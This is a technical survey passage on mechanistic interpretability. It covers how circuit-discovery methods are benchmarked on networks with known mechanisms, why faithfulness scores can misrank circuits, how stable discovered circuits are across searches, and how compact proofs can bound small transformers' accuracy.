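A search always returns some circuit, but nobody knows the correct circuit for an ordinary language model. Hand-traced circuits are a poor standard because they are incomplete. Some researchers therefore build a network whose mechanism they already know, run a discovery method on it, and check whether the method recovers that mechanism.

### Building a network with a known circuit

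Lindner, Kramár and colleagues wrote a compiler for this purpose, which they describe in *Tracr* (2023). It turns a short program, written in a language called RASP, directly into transformer weights, without any training. For example, a program might report what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". A transformer can do this in two steps:

1. An MLP layer writes 1 at every "x" and 0 at every other token.
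2. An attention head attends equally to every position up to the current one and averages these numbers.

For "x a x x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The correct circuit contains this MLP layer and this head, so a method that misses either one returns the wrong circuit.

Compiled weights have a much simpler structure than trained ones. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained another network to recover the program from the compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. They attribute this to the weights' simple structure. A discovery method could also benefit from this simplicity and then fail on a network that learned its task from data.

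*InterpBench* (2024), by Gupta and colleagues, combines known circuits with weights learned by gradient descent. It contains 85 transformers trained to implement circuits from Tracr. Training applies the swaps used in causal abstraction to both the compiled network and the new one, then adjusts the new network's weights to make their outputs agree. It also penalises the new network if swapping activations outside the circuit changes its output. One further model, with six layers of four heads each, implements a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit.

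Even when a circuit is known, which edges count as correct can be unclear. InterpBench specifies components, but many discovery methods select edges. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted one InterpBench circuit with 30 listed edges into a form that edge-based methods could use. They had to keep 587 edges to reproduce its outputs, because each component in the circuit also sends its output along edges that the list omits.

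### The MIB leaderboard

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, mainly compares methods on ordinary trained models. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are the Mary and John task, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each method ranks a model's components or edges, and MIB tests circuits of different sizes on private prompts.

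Since the correct circuits are unknown, MIB's two main scores rely on faithfulness. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the network, they are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that strongly favour the right answer. The circuit–model distance (CMD) increases with any difference from the full model, so lower is better. If every circuit matched the full model exactly, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 3, CPR would be 3 and CMD would be 2.

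*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists results for the original methods and for new competition entries. Among the original methods, the version of EAP-IG that mixes input embeddings had or tied for the highest CPR in 7 of 11 model-task combinations. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of four methods, which raised CPR for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task from 1.85 to 2.43. Nikankin and colleagues filtered out edges whose estimated effects changed sign between samples of the data, and achieved especially good CMD scores. In a January 2026 study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues reported that relevance patching had the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama 3.1.

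MIB also includes an InterpBench network, where the score measures how well a method separates the known circuit's edges from the rest. EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78 on this network, ahead of EAP-IG's 0.71. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG did better, with a CMD of 0.03 compared with 0.29 for EAP with mean ablation. One network and a small gap are weak evidence about which method is better, but the results show that methods can rank differently on faithfulness than on finding the right edges.

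### A leader that overshoots

By September 2026, the official leader was Matryoshka attribution (MAttr), with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method learns a score for every edge. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, uses the scores to make a mask of that size, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. A single training run therefore ranks the edges for circuits of every size.

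An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. This is good if the aim is a circuit that performs the task well, but not if the aim is to explain the model. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide low faithfulness at others. CPR also gives little weight to small circuits, since those with up to 10% of the edges determine only about a tenth of the score. A random ranking can score about 0.25 just from circuits with more than half the edges.

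*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on MIB's public test set. JuntaLearner learns which groups of components have the largest effect when it patches them together. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, while JuntaLearner had the better CMD.

They also added a measure of necessity called "kill", which patches the circuit and compares the damage with that from patching every candidate component. A large effect may only mean that the circuit contains something every task needs. In GPT-2 small, for example, patching the first MLP layer disrupts all the tasks they tested. Their "net" measure therefore subtracts the average damage to other tasks. JuntaLearner did better on both measures, but it trains by patching the circuit, while MAttr trains by patching everything else. Each method therefore did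 best on measures close to its training objective.

### The ablation is part of the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to apparently minor choices in the ablation, such as whether to ablate components or edges. Suppose a circuit includes component A and its edge to the output, but not its edge to component B. Ablating edges replaces the signal from A to B, but ablating components leaves it alone because A is in the circuit, so B receives information that the proposed circuit doesn't provide.

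The replacement values also matter. With mean ablation over a single template, the circuit only has to choose the name, whereas zero ablation also removes the grammatical information, so the circuit has to do more. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size on two measures:

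- Faithfulness is the negative KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, averaged over 100 validation prompts.
- Held-out agreement is the percentage of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit, with resampling, gives the same answer as the full model. For the greater-than task, it is instead the percentage of answers that are valid later years.

A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with higher faithfulness has lower held-out agreement. The comparison covered ten InterpBench networks and four tasks with hand-traced circuits: Mary and John, greater-than, Python documentation and acronyms.

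They first made circuits without any discovery method, by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components in a known or hand-traced circuit with others. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four hand-traced tasks. On greater-than, switching to zero ablation raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score had held-out agreement 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit, on average.

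They then compared circuits two at a time, both found by the same discovery method. Edge-SP, like Edge Pruning, trains a mask over the edges. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four hand-traced tasks.

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

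Changing the metric didn't solve the problem. With resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of these pairs, probability difference 17.6% and logit difference 16.4%.

Geng and colleagues blame "context distortion". The components in the circuit still compute normally, but some of their inputs are replaced with values from another prompt, averages or zeros. A circuit may score well because it is robust to these unusual inputs, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

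To test this explanation, they chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits whose held-out agreement differed by at least 0.5 points. Without changing either circuit, they restored some of the ablated signals to their values from the full model's run on the same prompt. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random sets of signals on the validation prompts, then checked the successful sets on the held-out prompts. In 96 of the 100 cases, restoring at least one of these sets corrected the faithfulness ranking on both the validation and held-out prompts, placing the circuit with higher held-out agreement first. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough, often just the missing inputs to a single component.

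### How much of this is a failure of faithfulness?

Held-out agreement is not a neutral standard, because it also relies on resampling. When faithfulness uses resampling too, both measures test the circuits in the same kind of altered context, so the alteration alone can't explain why they disagree. The two measures also differ in the prompts used and in what researchers measure.

Comparing answers can favour a different circuit from comparing whole distributions. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%.

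| | Mary | John | Same answer as the model? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 49% | 51% | No | 0.0008 |
| Circuit B | 99% | 1% | Yes | 1.57 |

Circuit A scores higher than circuit B on faithfulness but lower on held-out agreement. Geng and colleagues would count this as a misranking if it happened across a whole set of prompts, even though A is much closer to what the model computes. They acknowledge that a small change near a tie can reverse an answer. The similar rates for the other two metrics don't rule out this explanation, because those metrics measure how strongly a circuit favours the correct answer, while agreement usually counts only which answer ranks first.

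Many of the differences are also small. With resampling, the median loss for misranked pairs of discovered circuits on the hand-traced tasks was 0.67 percentage points. Geng and colleagues tested each of the 100 held-out prompts with three different replacement prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of at least five points. Chance differences between the two sets of prompts could explain some of the other misrankings.

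The restoration experiment shows that the ablated signals can determine which circuit scores higher. But with up to 50 attempts per pair, some sets of signals might reverse a close ranking regardless of what caused it, and Geng and colleagues didn't run matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs and count how often it reverses the ranking.

The evidence against zero ablation is stronger, because some of it comes from networks with a known mechanism. In one InterpBench network, zero ablation gave the edited circuit a higher score than the known circuit in 129 of 180 comparisons. In these cases, the edited circuits' held-out agreement was 61 points lower on average. With resampling, the edited circuit scored higher in only two of the 180. Resampling therefore seems much safer for choosing between circuits, though it is a poor guide when their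 scores are close.

### From built networks to trained ones

Misranking was more common in the trained models than in InterpBench. With resampling, the rates for discovered circuits were 18.0% in the trained models and 8.7% in InterpBench. Part of this gap comes from ties, because a pair of circuits with the same held-out agreement cannot count as misranked. Only 15% of the trained-model pairs were tied, compared with about 38% of the InterpBench pairs. Without the ties, the rates would be about 21% for the trained models and 14% for InterpBench. The tasks and circuits also differ, so Geng and colleagues don't attribute the remaining gap to the way the networks were made.

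Good results on built networks can also make a method look better than it is. EAP-IG's circuits averaged at least 99.7% held-out agreement on each of the ten InterpBench tasks, but only 34.5% on the Python documentation task. The hand-traced circuit did no better on that task, at 34.0%, so the task's limit of 24 edges may be too low. Even on the built networks, high agreement doesn't prove that EAP-IG found the intended edges, because a different circuit could give the same answers.

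The trained models in this comparison are small too. Three of the four tasks use GPT-2 small, and the documentation task uses a four-layer network without MLP layers. MIB includes models with up to 8 billion parameters, but has no known circuits for its trained models. The Tracr paper predicts that nobody will ever compile a full language model with Tracr, so a direct test at that scale is unlikely.

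Failures on networks built with known mechanisms are more informative. On one InterpBench task, EAP's circuits averaged only 26% held-out agreement, while the known circuit scored 100% at the same size. If a method misses a simple mechanism in a small network, researchers need other evidence before relying on it in a large one.

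## Whether repeated searches find the same circuit

A discovery method works from a sample of prompts, so the circuit it finds is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Researchers can repeat the search and see how far the results agree. They usually measure agreement with the Jaccard index:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an overlap of 72/128, or about 0.56.

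### Searching again with new data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated EAP-IG searches in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, using the Mary and John, greater-than and subject–verb agreement tasks. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing examples at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed. They also generated new examples and paraphrased existing prompts.

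| Change to the data | Average overlap | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated examples | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, and a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original examples on average.

Part of the instability comes from the network itself, because an edge matters more on some prompts than on others. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. A cut-off then magnifies small differences. If the cut-off is 0.100, an edge that averages 0.101 in one sample and 0.099 in another is included only in the first circuit.

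Changing the method's settings could reduce the overlap to below 0.1. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found a 10-edge circuit that shared only 3 edges with the most typical circuit, which had 28. Their overlap was 3/35, or 0.086. The circuits in this comparison had only 3 to 33 edges, so each edge had a large effect on the overlap. On the Mary and John task, the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap there is mostly between circuits that don't reproduce the model's behavior.

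Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits that other researchers had used as reference answers for discovery methods. Each test starts from a null hypothesis that describes an ideal circuit:

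- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely as not to score higher than the full network (a probability between 0.4 and 0.6). The test counts how often it does.
- **Independence:** once the circuit's edges are gone, the scores of the remaining network are unrelated to those of the full network. The test shuffles one set of scores many times and checks whether the real pairing shows a stronger relationship than the shuffled ones.
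- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, in over 90% of comparisons. To get irrelevant edges, the researchers add random paths to the circuit.

A circuit passes if the test does not reject the null hypothesis. This is weak evidence for the circuit, because a test with too little data would not reject the hypothesis either. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

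| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, two-layer network | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, four-layer network | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The minimality result for the documentation circuit is unclear. The paper's main results list it as a pass, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differed significantly from irrelevant edges.

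The Mary and John circuit scored higher than the full network on only 24% of prompts, and the greater-than circuit on 7%. Both circuits failed on independence, so the rest of the network still carries information about the task. Both also contain unnecessary edges, since removing about a fifth of the Mary and John circuit's edges, or half of the greater-than circuit's, hardly affected faithfulness.

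These circuits are still far from arbitrary. In a more lenient test, Shi and colleagues compared them with random circuits of various sizes. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Searches can also disagree because several circuits meet the criteria equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

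The researchers then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if only 0 counts as "off", but an AND gate if both 0 and 1 do. The researchers kept every set of readings that fitted the activations throughout the circuit. They found an average of 535.8 sets per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

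They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that respond to swaps as each algorithm predicts. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so the test could not distinguish between the two algorithms.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, so a harder task may allow fewer explanations.

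These counts overstate the number of distinct mechanisms. Two circuits that differ by one harmless connection count as two, and the gate readings only have to fit the activations, not predict the effects of interventions. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that reliably lets them do so.

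### Two circuits with 4% overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits by training masks over the edges of GPT-2 with a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. On the Mary and John task, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both always scored the right name above the wrong one. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

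Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but 20 random sets of edges as small as these circuits would almost never share even one. With only those 11 edges, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time, and with only three of them, it did so 86.7% of the time. These three form a single path from the input through the first MLP layer to the value input of head 10.7, and from there to the output.

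Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. The researchers set all missing inputs to zero, so the isolated head has no information about where to attend and should attend equally to every position. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head would lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary". This probably explains why the tiny circuit works, but the full network solves the task differently.

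When the researchers barred the search from using these three edges, it found no circuit with over 80% accuracy on the mixed prompts. It did find accurate circuits on prompts with only one order of names. The researchers conclude that no edge is indispensable, but prompts with a single order are a much easier test, because a circuit can pass by always choosing the first name or always choosing the second.

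Stricter training goals gave more consistent circuits. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning only to choose the right name, the lowest overlap between two runs was 0.064. When they trained it to match the full network's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 0.340.

There is also a proof that, under certain assumptions, circuits with little overlap can give the same answers. The proof relies on there being so many possible subsets of edges that some must add up to nearly the same output. These subsets need not be separate mechanisms that the network learned.

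### Circuits that look different but work alike

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether structural differences between circuits reflect differences in what they do. In their copying task, a model reads six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and must predict the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture weighted by how often each word occurs in the training data. The researchers ran ACDC on three samples for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

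| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and this difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also had more edges. But the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own, so these differences don't show that the models process rare words differently. The researchers call this mismatch between structure and performance "phantom specialization".

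In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy depended on the direction of transfer, which the averages don't show. Circuits for the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits for the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

Much of the variation came from the search itself. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges for a given band appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other samples from that band. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M parameters, while edges found in all five recovered only 14–71%.

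The scoring method can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a chosen component, not just the edges the search selected. For the edges found in all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%.

To check that their tests could detect real specialization, the researchers trained small transformers on two rules, copying a token from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after the other. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. A circuit for one rule was only 58% accurate on the other, little better than guessing between the two rules' answers.

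This control shows that the tests can detect a large difference between mechanisms, but not that they can detect a subtle one in an ordinary language model. For the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes each edge at every token position at once, so it would miss bands that use the same edge at different positions.

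The study covers one family of models and relies mainly on ACDC, with three samples per condition. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands, but those for rarer words were not consistently larger.

### Circuits that depend on the prompt

A search can also give different results because the network works differently on different prompts. In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues found two groups of circuits, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they found more groups, which were smaller and followed the wording of the sentence. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language.

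A sample with a different mix of prompts could therefore give a different average circuit even if the search had no noise. But Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one group works on another group's prompts, so some of the differences between the groups' circuits may not affect performance.

Their comparison also includes the signals that pass between components, which a list of edges leaves out. In mGPT, many of the same components handle all four languages but often receive different signals. Two circuits with the same edges may therefore compute the answer differently.

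### Noisy methods or many equivalent circuits?

Searches may disagree only because they are noisy, in which case there is one best circuit for a given set of prompts and better searches should find it. But if the network contains many equivalent circuits, even a perfect search with unlimited data could not single one out. Bayat Makou and colleagues see direct evidence both of noisy searches and of different edge sets that do the same job. They do not claim to show that a network runs several independent mechanisms for one task.

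More data and exact patching would help distinguish these explanations. If the disagreement is only noise, the overlap should approach 1 as the sample size grows. If the overlap levels off well below 1, or the circuits settle into distinct groups, noise cannot fully explain the disagreement. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues sometimes found several peaks in the distribution of overlaps. This could indicate distinct groups of circuits, but a few borderline edges could produce the same pattern. Researchers can reduce noise by keeping only the edges that most searches find. Some newer methods also certify that a circuit is stable.

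A more direct test would be to take two circuits with little overlap and remove from the full network only the edges that belong to one of them. If the other is an independent mechanism, the network should still do the task, and the same should hold with the roles reversed.

Chen and colleagues' results come close to this test. Removing their first Mary and John circuit left 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, but the network then chose the right name only 46% of the time. This suggests the second circuit is not a working alternative inside the full network, even though it does the task perfectly when everything else is set to zero. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the removal also took out the 96 edges the two circuits share, and training had favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task. If the network had still succeeded, self-repair could also have explained the result.

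## Proofs that use a mechanism to bound a model's accuracy

A test on sampled prompts proves nothing about the inputs it leaves out, and running a network on every possible input soon becomes impossible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using the mechanism as a shortcut. If researchers know how a network gets its answers, they should be able to prove that it is right on most inputs without running them all. The result is a theorem of the form

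accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

A good proof is short and gives a lower bound b close to the model's true accuracy. A vague or mistaken explanation should make the proof longer or b lower, so the proof's length and the tightness of its bound also measure how well the researchers understand the network.

Each proof combines a program that computes b from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short and holds for every network of the same design, whatever its weights, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes. The proof works like an ablation that sets everything the explanation leaves out to its worst possible value, instead of zero or an average.

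### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to read four integers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each network has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. The 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs are few enough to check them all and compare the proven bounds with the true accuracy. Across 151 networks trained from different random seeds, accuracy averaged 99.92%.

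The output splits into two parts:

logits = Σ_j A_j · copy(t_j) + direct(t_last)

Here A_j is the attention from the last position to number t_j, copy(t_j) is what the head adds to the logits when it attends to t_j, and direct(t_last) is what the last number adds to the logits without passing through the head. The order of the numbers barely affects the head.

The head attends most to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. Copying works for numbers above about 6, because attending to one of them raises that number's logit more than any other logit. Copying is less reliable for smaller numbers, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 inputs consist entirely of numbers below 7.

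To prove that an answer is right, the program needs a lower limit on the right answer's lead over every wrong answer:

lead ≥ a · m − (1 − a) · w − d

- a is the least attention that the largest number can receive.
- m is the lead when all the attention goes to the largest number.
- w is the most that attention to any other number can favour a wrong answer.
- d allows for the direct part and for small effects of position.

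In one of the networks, m is usually at least 7 and w is about 43. Suppose d is zero and the other three numbers are all equal, which gives them as much attention as possible for a given gap below the largest number.

| Gap below the largest number | Attention to the largest, a | Lead is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | −16.3 |
| 2 | 80% | −3.1 |
| 3 | 93% | 3.6 |

With these typical values, the formula proves the answer right when the gap is 3 or more. It proves nothing when the gap is smaller, so the program has to count those inputs as wrong, even though the network gets nearly all of them right. In the actual proofs, the required gap depends on the numbers involved and is usually between 1 and 5. In this network, the gap is too small for about 6.9% of inputs.

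### Where the bound loses accuracy

Most of the remaining loss comes from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose two parts of the network both depend on a number y, which is either 1 or 2. The first part adds 10 to the lead when y is 1 and 0 when y is 2, and the second does the reverse. The total is always 10, but a program that finds each part's minimum separately gets 0 + 0 = 0. Checking every combination avoids this loss but takes longer.

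Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that make this trade-off differently. One runs the network on every input. The "cubic" proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Because attention takes a weighted average, they could prove that a network is right on a sequence with more different numbers if it is right on all the simpler sequences made from them. The other 100 strategies check fewer cases than the cubic proof by finding more of the worst cases separately.

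| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a correction for shared variation | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest limits on attention and the direct part | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The correction in the fourth row addresses the problem in the example with y. It moves the average of one part into the other before finding the minimums, so variation that cancels out no longer counts as a loss. The last proof reduces the computation needed to check attention and the direct part, but not the copying, so it saves little computation overall.

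The proofs save more computation on longer inputs. For 20 numbers, running the model on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average lower bound of 88.4% on accuracy. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

It is less clear whether these bounds measure understanding. Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation and left fewer free parameters for the computation to fill in, but they gave looser bounds because every simplification discards some detail. A fairer comparison keeps the type of proof fixed. Proofs that treat attention as depending only on the size of each number gave tighter bounds for networks in which this is closer to the truth. In the clearest case, this closeness explained 41% of the variation in the bounds.

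The theorems also treat the weights as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Gross and colleagues left it to future work to prove that the rounding doesn't matter.

### Noise that adds up only in the worst case

The main obstacle they identify is "structureless noise", the small, irregular part of the weights left after they remove everything they can explain. If 100 independent errors are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their sum is typically about 10 from zero. But a proof that doesn't account for how the errors combine has to allow for a sum as far from zero as 100.

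The model's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices: the embeddings of the last number, the query weights, the key weights and the embeddings of all the numbers. The proof removes the main patterns from each matrix, then has to limit how much the remainder could raise one number's score relative to another's. Making a number larger by one adds about 7 to its score, so dividing the limit by 7 gives roughly the largest gap between two numbers that the remainder could cancel out.

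| How the limit is computed | Limit | Gap that noise could cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and read off the largest difference | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them out and use the product's largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Multiply the four matrices' largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Track differences through the matrices in linear time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the four matrices' overall sizes (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | 396 |

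The numbers only go up to 63, so the last limit is useless. The noise actually has little effect, but the researchers could prove a tight limit only by multiplying out the matrices, which is the computation they wanted to avoid.

Some of this noise may have structure that they missed. When they replaced the leftover entries with random ones, the largest difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations above that average. Even so, they suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across a network's layers. If they are right, a poor bound doesn't always mean researchers have misunderstood the mechanism.

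### Modular addition as an area under a curve

The first proofs covered networks without MLP layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers with 512 neurons in the MLP layer. They add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks place each number at an angle on a circle and average the two points. The average lies at half the angle of the sum, so the MLP layer has to double the angle. Nobody had yet explained this doubling without testing the layer on every input.

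Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

The inputs are a and b, c is a possible answer, and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The integral runs from −π to π, and the right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder. Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. Its input weights set φ, and its output weights supply 2φ. In the network the researchers studied most closely, the output angles were almost exactly twice the input angles.

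The explanation leads to a proof because the relevant part of the curve never has a slope steeper than 2. A rectangle of width 0.1, centred on its neuron's angle, can therefore differ from the area under the curve by at most 0.005. Adding up these limits takes time proportional to the number of neurons and gives a bound that covers all inputs at once.

For the network's four main frequencies, the proof gives upper bounds on the error of 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors are 3% to 5%. Much of the gap comes from the proof's assumption that all the rectangles err in the same direction. In practice, areas that are too large partly cancel those that are too small. The proof bounds only the error of the MLP's approximation, so it doesn't establish how often the network gives the right answer.

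The researchers also explained how the network handles inputs a and b that lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their average is then close to the centre and carries almost no information about the angle. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and the signal from this second response is strong for exactly those inputs.

### Testing rival explanations of the same network

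Proofs are especially useful when researchers disagree about a mechanism. Two earlier studies gave different explanations of networks that learn to combine rearrangements of objects. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must output the single rearrangement z that has the same effect as the two combined. One study explained the network through matrices that represent the rearrangements. The other proposed that neurons respond to cosets, which are sets of related rearrangements.

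Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both had missed. The networks mainly represent the five objects as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and a rearrangement moves the points as it moves the objects. Pairs of points then determine the neurons' weights. On this account, the score for an answer z depends only on the combination

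x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹

where x⁻¹ undoes x, y⁻¹ undoes y and ⋆ combines rearrangements. For the right answer, the three cancel out and leave every object in place. This is true of all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so a network that follows the account exactly is right on all of them if it is right on one. The proof uses this symmetry:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Run it once to find how far the right answer leads the others.
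3. For each pair of inputs, limit how much the real network's output can differ from the idealised one's.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

If the lead is 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must be right. If the difference could be as large as 6, the proof fails for that pair, even if the network's answer is correct.

Computing the bound took an average of 0.75 seconds on 100 networks, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The bound was at least 95% for 45 networks and close to zero for about half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7%.

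A proof based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. The explanation may still be correct, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and some of the worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. But the earlier evidence for it was also weak. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the same interventions on a network that could not be using cosets, the results pointed in the same direction. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one only justifies further investigation.

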